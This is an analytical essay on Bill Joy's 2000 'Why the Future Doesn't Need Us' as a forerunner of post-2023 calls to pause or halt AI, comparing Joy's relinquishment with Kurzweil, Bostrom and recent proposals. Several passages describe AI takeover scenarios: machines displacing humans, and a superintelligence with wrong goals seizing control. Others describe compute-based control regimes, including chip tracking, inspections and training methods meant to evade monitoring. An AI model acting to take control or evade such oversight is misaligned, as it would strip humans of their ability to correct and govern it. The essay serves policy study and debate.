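# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" as a forerunner of calls to pause or halt AI

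## What Joy argued in 2000 and what he asked for

The technology magazine *Wired* ran "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, as its April 2000 cover story. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which he abbreviated as GNR, could cause human extinction in the twenty-first century, and that people should give up some research in these fields. He counted machine intelligence under robotics. Since 2023, a number of scientists and campaigners have called for a temporary pause in AI development or for a halt with no fixed end. Joy's essay is an obvious candidate for a forerunner of those calls.

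Part of the essay's effect came from who Joy was. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had led the design of a widely used version of the Unix operating system. He then co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, became its chief scientist and worked on the Java programming language. In a news report on the essay, Markoff (2000) pointed out that such warnings had usually come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream.

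### How he came to write it

Joy dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. (Kurzweil placed the bar at Lake Tahoe in a panel discussion printed in 2002 as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*.) Kurzweil argued that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record and left with part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

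The book quoted a long passage on what would follow if machines could do everything better than people. Readers learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. His bombs had killed three people and gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

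Around the same time, Joy read *Robot*, by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, who made a similar case from biology and economics. Moravec wrote that after a land bridge joined the Americas, northern placental mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market robots would do the same to humans, because robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Taxes and other government coercion might delay this, perhaps for a long while, but Moravec expected robots to succeed us in the end. Joy took his worry to a friend, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, who said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

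Advances in hardware made the issue urgent for Joy. He had expected the steady improvement of computer chips to run out around 2010. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical, and Joy concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years, long enough to build what Kurzweil and Moravec described. That October he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). In the talk he already described the dangers, including that small groups could wield the new technologies, but he asked only for a discussion. He added the call to give up research in the *Wired* version.

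### The argument

The essay wanders through Joy's childhood, his grandmother's views on antibiotics, Thoreau and the Dalai Lama. In order, its argument runs like this:

1. The products of GNR can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered virus, a microscopic machine or a robot that builds robots can multiply and get out of control.
2. Making them will take knowledge. Nuclear weapons required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale programmes. GNR will require neither rare materials nor large plants.
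3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause mass harm, on purpose or by accident. Joy called this knowledge-enabled mass destruction.
4. Companies are developing these technologies for profit and under competitive pressure, whereas governments largely controlled the weapons of the twentieth century. Each advance looks sensible by itself, and the danger accumulates.
5. Escape into space is no answer. It would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left.
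6. Defensive shields fail too. They would come too late, and building them would be at least as dangerous as the thing they were meant to stop.
7. Only relinquishment remains: limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy had particular disasters in mind for the first three steps. For genetics, he pointed to Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a contagious disease that kills selectively. For nanotechnology, he described "gray goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that outcompetes living things and consumes the biosphere, possibly after a simple laboratory accident. He took that scenario from Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made Joy an enthusiast for nanotechnology in the 1980s.

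Joy's argument depends mostly on step 2, which in 2000 was a forecast. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that genetic work still needed laboratory experiments, but he expected biologists to do more and more of it by computation, until the barrier to entry disappeared. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) he predicted that in twenty or thirty years anyone with a vastly more powerful personal computer could manufacture whatever they could design. He also gave Salon seven reasons GNR would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology. Several repeat the steps above. The others are the speed of change, the impossibility of calling back something deadly once it is loose, the blurring of the line between machines and life, and the difficulty of predicting anything specific when so many fields advance at once.

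Joy's case against shields is thinner. Drexler had proposed an "immune system" of protective nanomachines for the whole biosphere, and Joy objected that it could suffer an autoimmune disorder and attack what it was supposed to protect. He asserts in two sentences that shields against genetics and robotics face similar difficulties. He argued the point better in the interview with Walker, where he said that a defender has to stop every virus, including ones nobody has seen yet, and that an immune system that good is impossible. But Joy reaches his conclusion by eliminating alternatives, so it is only as strong as his list of them, and he barely considers ordinary regulation. An endnote cites David Forrest's argument that liability law is inadequate because no developer could ever cover the cost of a destroyed biosphere. That leaves government regulation, which Joy dismisses as "not a comforting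 thought". A reader who thinks better of regulation, or of imperfect defences, can accept the first five steps of his argument and still reject the last.

Joy relied on other people for the size of the risk. He reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, but he left out the time span. According to Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of Leslie's book, Leslie put the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Such numbers were very uncertain. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) began with a "guesstimate" of 5 percent over 500 years and raised it to 40 percent because of the doomsday argument. According to that argument, people alive today would be exceptionally early among all humans if humanity lasted for millions of years, but their position would be ordinary if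 it died out soon, and this counts in favour of an early end. Someone who rejects that reasoning is left near 5 percent. Leslie's estimate also covered nuclear war, ozone loss and many other dangers, and he thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries off. It therefore gives little support to an alarm about GNR in the next few decades. Joy's case did not depend on the estimate, since he thought that even a possible extinction called for great caution.

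### Two worries about machines

Joy had two separate fears about intelligent machines, and later debates often merge them.

One danger Joy described is that machines could displace humans. In Kaczynski's passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This happens without people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. In Kaczynski's second scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer has any use for everyone else. In Moravec's version, machines outcompete humans and displace them. Joy added that copying human minds into machines would not save us, because the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand. He was uneasy that he might be building the tools for "the technology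 that may replace our species".

Joy's other fear was that a few people would use technology destructively, which would not require intelligent machines. He stressed this fear to Salon, saying that he worried about "crazy people" and not about companies. According to notes that a listener posted on one of his radio talks, ceding control to AI was Kaczynski's concern and not Joy's. The notes are second-hand and fit poorly with the essay, which gives a lot of room to Kaczynski and Moravec. Joy was also inconsistent about who the dangerous few were. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw.

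Steps 1 to 3 support the fear of destructive use, and keeping dangerous knowledge from most people would at least address that fear. It would not prevent drift, which comes from everyone adopting machines that work well. To prevent drift, people would have to give up the machines themselves.

### The atomic bomb as a warning

Joy used the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as evidence that technologists do not stop of their own accord. In his telling, J. Robert Oppenheimer led the work at Los Alamos because Hitler might get the bomb first, a reason that disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some of the physicists thought that perhaps they should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to be founded, should know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy found this reason strange and thought the work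 more likely continued out of momentum, with the first test so close. The physicists went ahead with that test even though they had earlier worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. By Joy's account, a revised calculation had reduced the chance of destroying the world to three in a million.

Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that nations hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy called this a form of relinquishment. The report led to the Baruch Plan, which went to the United Nations in June 1946 but was never adopted. Following the historian Richard Rhodes, Joy partly blamed the sanctions that Bernard Baruch had insisted on adding, though he granted that Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had tested hydrogen bombs.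 Joy thought the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had begun roughly fifteen years too late, in 1957, and he did not want the same delay over GNR.

This history also weakens Joy's case, since he conceded that the situation was simpler in 1945 than in 2000, and relinquishment failed even then. He answered that this time there was no war and no implacable enemy, and that people were driven only by habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know. That removes the wartime excuse for continuing, but it also means that no single government could call the work off.

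### Relinquishment

Joy cited biological weapons as a case where giving up a dangerous technology had succeeded. The United States had stopped developing them unilaterally and without preconditions, on the reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but are then easy to duplicate, so rogue states or terrorists would end up with them. Treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed, although, according to the same listener's notes, Joy acknowledged that the Russians had cheated. He hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons, or at least cutting the world's stock to 100, would help build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

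Joy thought GNR would be much harder to police than nuclear technology, because verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable, and instruments could detect tests and radioactivity, but GNR's military and commercial uses are not clearly separate. He therefore wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", with checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would have to expose trade secrets and individuals would lose some privacy, and he expected strong resistance from both. New kinds of intellectual property protection might reduce the harm. He suggested unpublished patents to Salon but doubted the idea almost at once, because it reminded him of Kafka and he could not see how anyone would enforce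 a largely secret patent.

Joy asked scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal sacrifice. He was following Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy came closest to stating a condition for stopping anything when he discussed his own work on making software more reliable. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world less safe.

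Joy's essay does not list research to ban, define when a technology becomes too dangerous, or name a body to enforce the limits. It also sets no duration, though the remark that certain knowledge "is too dangerous and is best forgone" sounds permanent. Joy wrote that humanity would first have to agree on what it wanted, and "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish". That agreement would be the hardest part, as he seems to have known. He told Salon that people's actions, the information or the tools had to be restricted, but did not say which. He told Walker that the institutions for such decisions did not exist, and told Markoff that he doubted whether commercial development could be restrained at all. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, thought the essay was mainly meant to start a discussion and found little of practical use in it beyond relinquishment itself.

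Joy's later proposals were more specific. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* relays two that he made in a magazine article. Businesses would have to insure against catastrophe when their peers judged their research risky, and guilds of scientists would have the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas. In *How much do we need to know?*, an interview with Huang (2006), he called for limiting access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power. These demands are milder than relinquishment because they let the research continue but restrict who can see it. The insurance proposal also conflicts with the endnote of his 2000 essay, according to which no developer could cover the loss of the biosphere.

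## How early critics and Nick Bostrom answered Joy

Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in October 2000, accepting most of Joy's account of the dangers but rejecting his remedy. Other critics thought Joy had exaggerated the dangers by leaving out the ways societies restrain technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most lasting answer. He took the risk of extinction as seriously as Joy did but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about what to do.

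### Kurzweil's narrower limits

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he objected to giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He argued that people with cancer would lose treatments, and that any company or country that stopped would fall behind those that carried on. Nanotechnology was also growing out of miniaturisation across all of industry, so nobody could close it down like a single programme. A ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. Like Joy, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski with some approval, in his case for the claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology without the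 bad.

Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle for a machine that has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defences tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance.

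Joy and Kurzweil were closer than this exchange suggests. Kurzweil described relinquishment as abandoning certain fields entirely, but Joy wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" and thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. Joy invited the broader reading by never saying which technologies he meant. Kurzweil reported that they agreed that technology should advance and disagreed only about how fine-grained the limits should be.

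Kurzweil's point about underground work is a stronger objection. Joy relied on inspections and whistleblowers, which can expose a company or a university department but not someone working alone. Kurzweil's own limits have the same gap, because someone who wants to cause harm will ignore the guideline and build a machine that carries its own instructions, so he has to depend on surveillance and defences. As evidence that defences work, he estimated that computer viruses had done damage worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected a far more intense response to anything lethal. Joy had already answered this comparison in his essay, pointing out that a computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network. People who fight computer viruses also learn from constant attacks that kill hardly anyone, but they might not get the chance to learn from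 the first attack with a pathogen that could kill most of humanity.

### Brown and Duguid on social brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks of the essay's publication. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties then drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetic engineering had looked just as unstoppable until about 1999, when consumers boycotted modified foods and the seed company Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid thought that Joy assumed that once a technology had taken its first step, all the later ones would be easy. They also argued that warnings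 such as his tend to prevent what they predict, because people hear them and act.

In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) argued that anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, and that the first artificial replicators would be too fragile to survive outside carefully controlled conditions. Society could also change the environment, as it had done with sanitation and health codes to fight disease. A virus that is too efficient kills its host and can then no longer spread. They faulted Joy for relying on principled individuals to refuse dangerous work, and called for new institutions on the scale of those Americans had founded in the early twentieth century. They also warned that exaggerating a technological threat could make civil liberties look like a luxury, just as Malthus's forecast that population would outrun food had provided a rationale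 for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

That warning applies to Joy, who accepted that verification would mean a loss of privacy. The charge that he left society out is only partly fair. His essay discusses public unease about modified food, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and an inspection regime larger than any before it. His appeal to scientists' consciences is one part of that scheme. But he also wrote that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", which ignores the restraints he had described himself.

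The reply's larger weakness is its examples. Nuclear plants and seed companies are big and visible, and they need licences and customers. A boycott does nothing to stop someone who makes a pathogen in private, the person Joy feared most. The nuclear example even supports Joy's case in one respect, because if protest and regulation could nearly stop a commercially promising technology, then societies can give things up in practice, at least when those things are large enough to see. Brown and Duguid's reassurance about robots is out of date. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as it had ever been from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and language models have long since passed that mark.

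### Existential risk

Bostrom presented an early version of his answer at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. The published paper, Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, cites the *Wired* essay, notes that the controversy around it had drawn attention to some of the same dangers, and thanks Joy for discussions. It is unknown how much those discussions influenced the paper. Bostrom had already published on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field) in 1998, and both men drew on many of the same authors, including Drexler, Leslie, Moravec and Kurzweil. These shared sources may explain the similarities between their arguments just as well as Joy's influence does.

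Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought it misguided to put the total probability of such an outcome below 25 percent. In his rough ranking of the causes of sudden extinction, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. He placed an accidental gray goo disaster several places lower because engineers could avoid self-replication or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. He also described a virus with long latency and high mortality, which could spread widely before it killed its hosts. That possibility weakens Brown and Duguid's point about efficient viruses.

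The paper also describes the danger that the builders of the first superintelligence might give it the wrong goal. Joy's essay barely touches on this. He worried instead that people would drift into dependence on machines or lose out to them in the market. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing them in the process. Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war.

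The second half of the definition matters most for relinquishment because it counts permanently losing our potential as an existential disaster, just like dying out. Permanently stopping technology can therefore be an existential disaster too. Bostrom listed a world government that halts progress among the possible causes, and wrote that failing to develop technological civilisation would be a disaster by definition. On this view, the chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology is zero.

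Joy was not asking for all technology to stop, so Bostrom's argument applies to his proposal only if the things given up forever include whatever would let people become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. Joy questioned the pursuit of near-immortality and thought that a mind copied into a robot would probably not be human. A reader who shares those doubts will not see a permanent stop to such research as a disaster. Bostrom thought this kind of outcome much less likely than sudden extinction.

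### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom based his alternative to relinquishment on the difficulty of enforcing a ban. He argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and a ban is especially hard to enforce on technologies that need no rare materials or large plants. Joy had cited those same features to explain why GNR was so dangerous. When individuals can build a technology more easily, there is therefore more reason to want a ban, but the ban is less likely to hold.

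A ban that some people break is sometimes good enough. Bostrom's example was a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where limited cheating does only limited damage. But with destructive machines that replicate in the wild, a single breach could end humanity.

A simple calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how demanding that is. Suppose that each actor able to build such a machine obeys the ban with a probability of 99.9 percent, and that the actors decide independently. With 10 actors, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 percent. With 1,000 actors, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. To bring that back to 1 percent, each actor would have to comply with a probability of 99.999 percent. The risk also grows over time. If 99.9 percent is the probability for a single year, even 10 actors reach a risk of nearly 10 percent within a decade. Real actors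 influence one another, and if they tend to break the rule together, the chance of at least one breach is lower than these figures. Even so, a ban is more likely to be broken when any competent graduate can do what it forbids than when only a few large laboratories can.

Bostrom thought some people would evade bans, but that people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers, an approach he called differential technological development. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could attack.

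This relies on the defensive technology arriving in time, and Joy had argued that it would not. Bostrom agreed that this would be difficult. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a global defence against it, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability. For that period he accepted something close to what Joy wanted, with nations limiting the uses of advanced nanotechnology and monitoring one another until reliable defences were in place. They would press any country that refused to join and, if persuasion failed, threaten or use force, even if that country had not attacked anyone. Joy's essay contains nothing so severe, but Bostrom's limits were temporary. He also imagined them starting when only one or a few leading laboratories had the technology, so that few parties would have to comply.

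Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence quickly. He argued that it could advise on policy and help people build defences against nanotechnology sooner, shortening the dangerous period. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, and people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". His main exception was the possibility that copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make easier, would be a better way to reach superintelligence.

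The weak point in this case for haste is the remark about facing the dangers anyway. Even if a danger is unavoidable, its size can depend on when we face it. If research can make superintelligence safer, waiting has a value that the 2002 argument leaves out. Bostrom took the opposite position to today's campaigners for a pause, and he had not yet weighed what they see as the main benefit of pausing.

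### From differential development to the timing of superintelligence

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom returned to Joy's central fear without relying on nanotechnology. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his main thought experiment, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from common materials. He considered a general stop to technological development unrealistic and thought that differential development would help only to a limited extent. He argued that protection against every kind of black ball would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. This is a harsher version of the trade-off between privacy and verification that Joy had proposed.

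Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made the idea more practical in a 2022 paper on differential technology development. They addressed governments and research funders, whose funding decisions already influence the order in which technologies are invented. They recommended delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward three kinds that reduce it: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it. This version does not require anyone to enforce a worldwide ban, but it offers less protection against a determined actor who does not need the funding.

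Bostrom has since taken up the question of waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a successful superintelligence could cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. In the simplest version, people choose between launching now and never launching. Launching gives the longer expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more years works out to an average of 42 years.

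In a second version, safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. Under Bostrom's formula, the best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, people should wait about eight months, and starting from 50 percent, a little over nine years. Starting from 5 percent, they should launch at once. Few people would want their government to accept a 19 percent chance of extinction, and the result depends heavily on the promise of a 1,400-year life. Bostrom's later versions assume that people are more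 cautious about gambling with their lives and value distant years less, which tends to lengthen the waits, but seldom by much.

He also argues that safety research will go fastest just after a system of the required ability exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He thinks an earlier or badly designed pause could backfire, because work might move to military programmes or less cooperative countries, or hardware might keep improving and make progress explosive when work resumed. He also fears that a temporary stop could harden into "permanent relinquishment". The word "relinquishment" is Joy's, but the paper does not cite him. The fear goes back to the 2002 definition, under which a permanent stop can be an existential disaster.

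These results depend on counting only the interests of people alive now, as the 2026 paper does. Bostrom had noted in 2002 that if a good future has to include most people now living, a delay that outlasts them is itself an existential disaster, but he set that consideration aside. His main rule then was to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster for the sake of humanity as a whole, including future generations. By that standard a long delay can be justified, and the 2026 paper notes that he had shown this in 2003. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a judgement about the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless called the paper a case for AI accelerationism, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice to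 develop the capability quickly better than it fits his advice to pause before using it.

### Joy's later position

Joy, meanwhile, had moved towards Kurzweil's narrower limits. In October 2005 the two men wrote "Recipe for Destruction" for the *New York Times*, after scientists had published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They called the genome's publication extremely foolish and described the genome as, in effect, the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They wanted scientific bodies to agree internationally on limits to such publications, and a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop defences against new viruses.

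Kurzweil could sign this without contradicting anything he had written in 2000, since it restricted one dangerous piece of information and left the field of virology alone. Joy had shifted more, because his essay had dismissed shields as too late and too dangerous, and he was now asking for a very large one. Bostrom had already recommended combining these two measures in biology, withholding the means of attack and speeding up the defence, although there is no evidence that Joy took the idea from him.

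In a 2006 TED talk, Joy, by then a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, said that people cannot pick the future but can steer it, and gave investment against pandemic flu as an example. He still feared what individuals could do with new technology, but he spoke as an investor choosing which technologies to speed up. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI since 2023, when an open letter calling for a six-month pause brought the question back into politics.

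## How calls to pause or stop AI since 2023 compare with Joy's

Four proposals since March 2023 have defined most of the debate about pausing or halting AI. All are narrower than the relinquishment Joy called for, because they do not cover genetics or nanotechnology. Three focus on building or training the most powerful systems and do not propose limits on knowledge. The fourth, a draft treaty, would also ban some AI research, which makes it the closest to Joy's proposal.

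### The proposals and what followed them

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories feared propaganda, job losses, loss of control over civilisation and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

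Two days after the letter reached the press, the institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not apply to all AI research or to products already on the market. The letter had over 1,100 signatures on 29 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and 31,810 by August 2026, but none of the leading companies paused.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter asked for far too little and did not sign it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* the same month, he predicted that building a superhuman AI under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted governments to shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track the chips sold, cap the computing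 power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improved. He also said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article came up at a White House press briefing within days. One reader objected that Yudkowsky was asking governments to commit in advance to striking other countries, even nuclear powers.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement, which it introduced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition is formally a pause, because it has conditions for resuming, but it could last as long as a halt, since the statement contains no test for either condition.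 The statement attracted a wider range of people than the 2023 letter. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 in its October newsletter, and the total had reached 134,015 by August 2026.

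A month later, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute published a draft treaty to show how such a prohibition might work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That limit is low enough to have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller ones would need none. People could keep using existing models.

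The restrictions would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. One possible condition for lifting them is several years of success in solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist.

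| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long | Who must comply | Means of checking | Main harms feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Dangerous GNR technologies and the pursuit of some knowledge | No stated period; the wording suggests permanence | Scientists, companies and countries | Inspections on site and in cyberspace, a code of conduct, whistleblowers | Extinction through knowledge-enabled mass destruction; displacement by machines |
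| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories | "Verifiable", with no method specified | Loss of control, replacement of humans, job losses, propaganda |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large training runs | Indefinitely | Everyone, including armed forces | Chip tracking, with force against violators | The death of everyone on Earth |
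| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Unstated | Unstated | Extinction, loss of control and freedom, economic displacement |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations; research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the checks | Until the danger has passed, potentially decades | All countries, under American and Chinese leadership | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers | Extinction through a superintelligence with the wrong goals |

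The fears in the last column have shifted since 2000. Joy worried most about what a few people might do with powerful knowledge. Scher and colleagues count terrorism and other misuse among AI's dangers, but think humanity would probably survive them. Their main concern is a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goals and permanently takes control away from humans. Joy also feared a loss of control, but mostly through growing dependence on machines and economic competition with them.

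The shift means that a restriction has to reach fewer people. Governments can prevent the first uncontrollable superintelligence mainly by stopping the few organisations able to build one, whereas preventing knowledge-enabled mass destruction requires keeping dangerous abilities away from every malicious individual. A ban on larger training runs could therefore work as its supporters intend and still leave the lone attacker Joy feared with access to every model already in circulation.

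### Why chips are easier to check than knowledge

Joy expected that the dangerous technologies of this century would not require rare materials or large facilities. But training the most capable AI systems requires something like both. Scher and colleagues note that developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. A data centre with 100,000 top-end chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. Intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000 chips, but finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

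The draft treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. The rule would barely affect hobbyists, but a secret project would need either a long time or many chips. Limiting chips also reduces the number of actors who must comply, which matters because even a small chance that each one cheats adds up quickly across many actors.

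But limits on chips become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22, the level where monitoring begins, in a little over four years. The same 16 chips could then train it in a week instead of two years. A single discovery can also speed up this decline. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

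A rough calculation, which is not in the draft, shows how much a limit on computing power alone could delay progress. Suppose the computing power behind the largest systems grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods contribute another factor of three, so that effective computing power grows 13.5-fold a year. If governments freeze computing power while methods keep improving at the same rate, five years' worth of progress takes about twelve years. The delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new methods, or shorter, if someone makes another discovery like the transformer, but progress would continue in either case.

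Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues argue that continued research would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. Their proposed treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or develops training methods that evade monitoring. Funding, teaching or publishing such research would be banned too. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

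The treaty comes closest to relinquishment because these limits apply to what people may find out and pass on. Its verification methods also look much like Joy's. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They admit that a few people pursuing a different approach on common hardware would be much harder to detect, and Joy's scheme has the same weakness.

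Scher and colleagues also reject relying on defences, for reasons similar to Joy's. They argue that some attacks may be cheap to carry out and practically impossible to stop, and that even a good defence may come too late. Their examples include biological weapons, and they suggest that a superintelligence might develop advanced nanotechnology.

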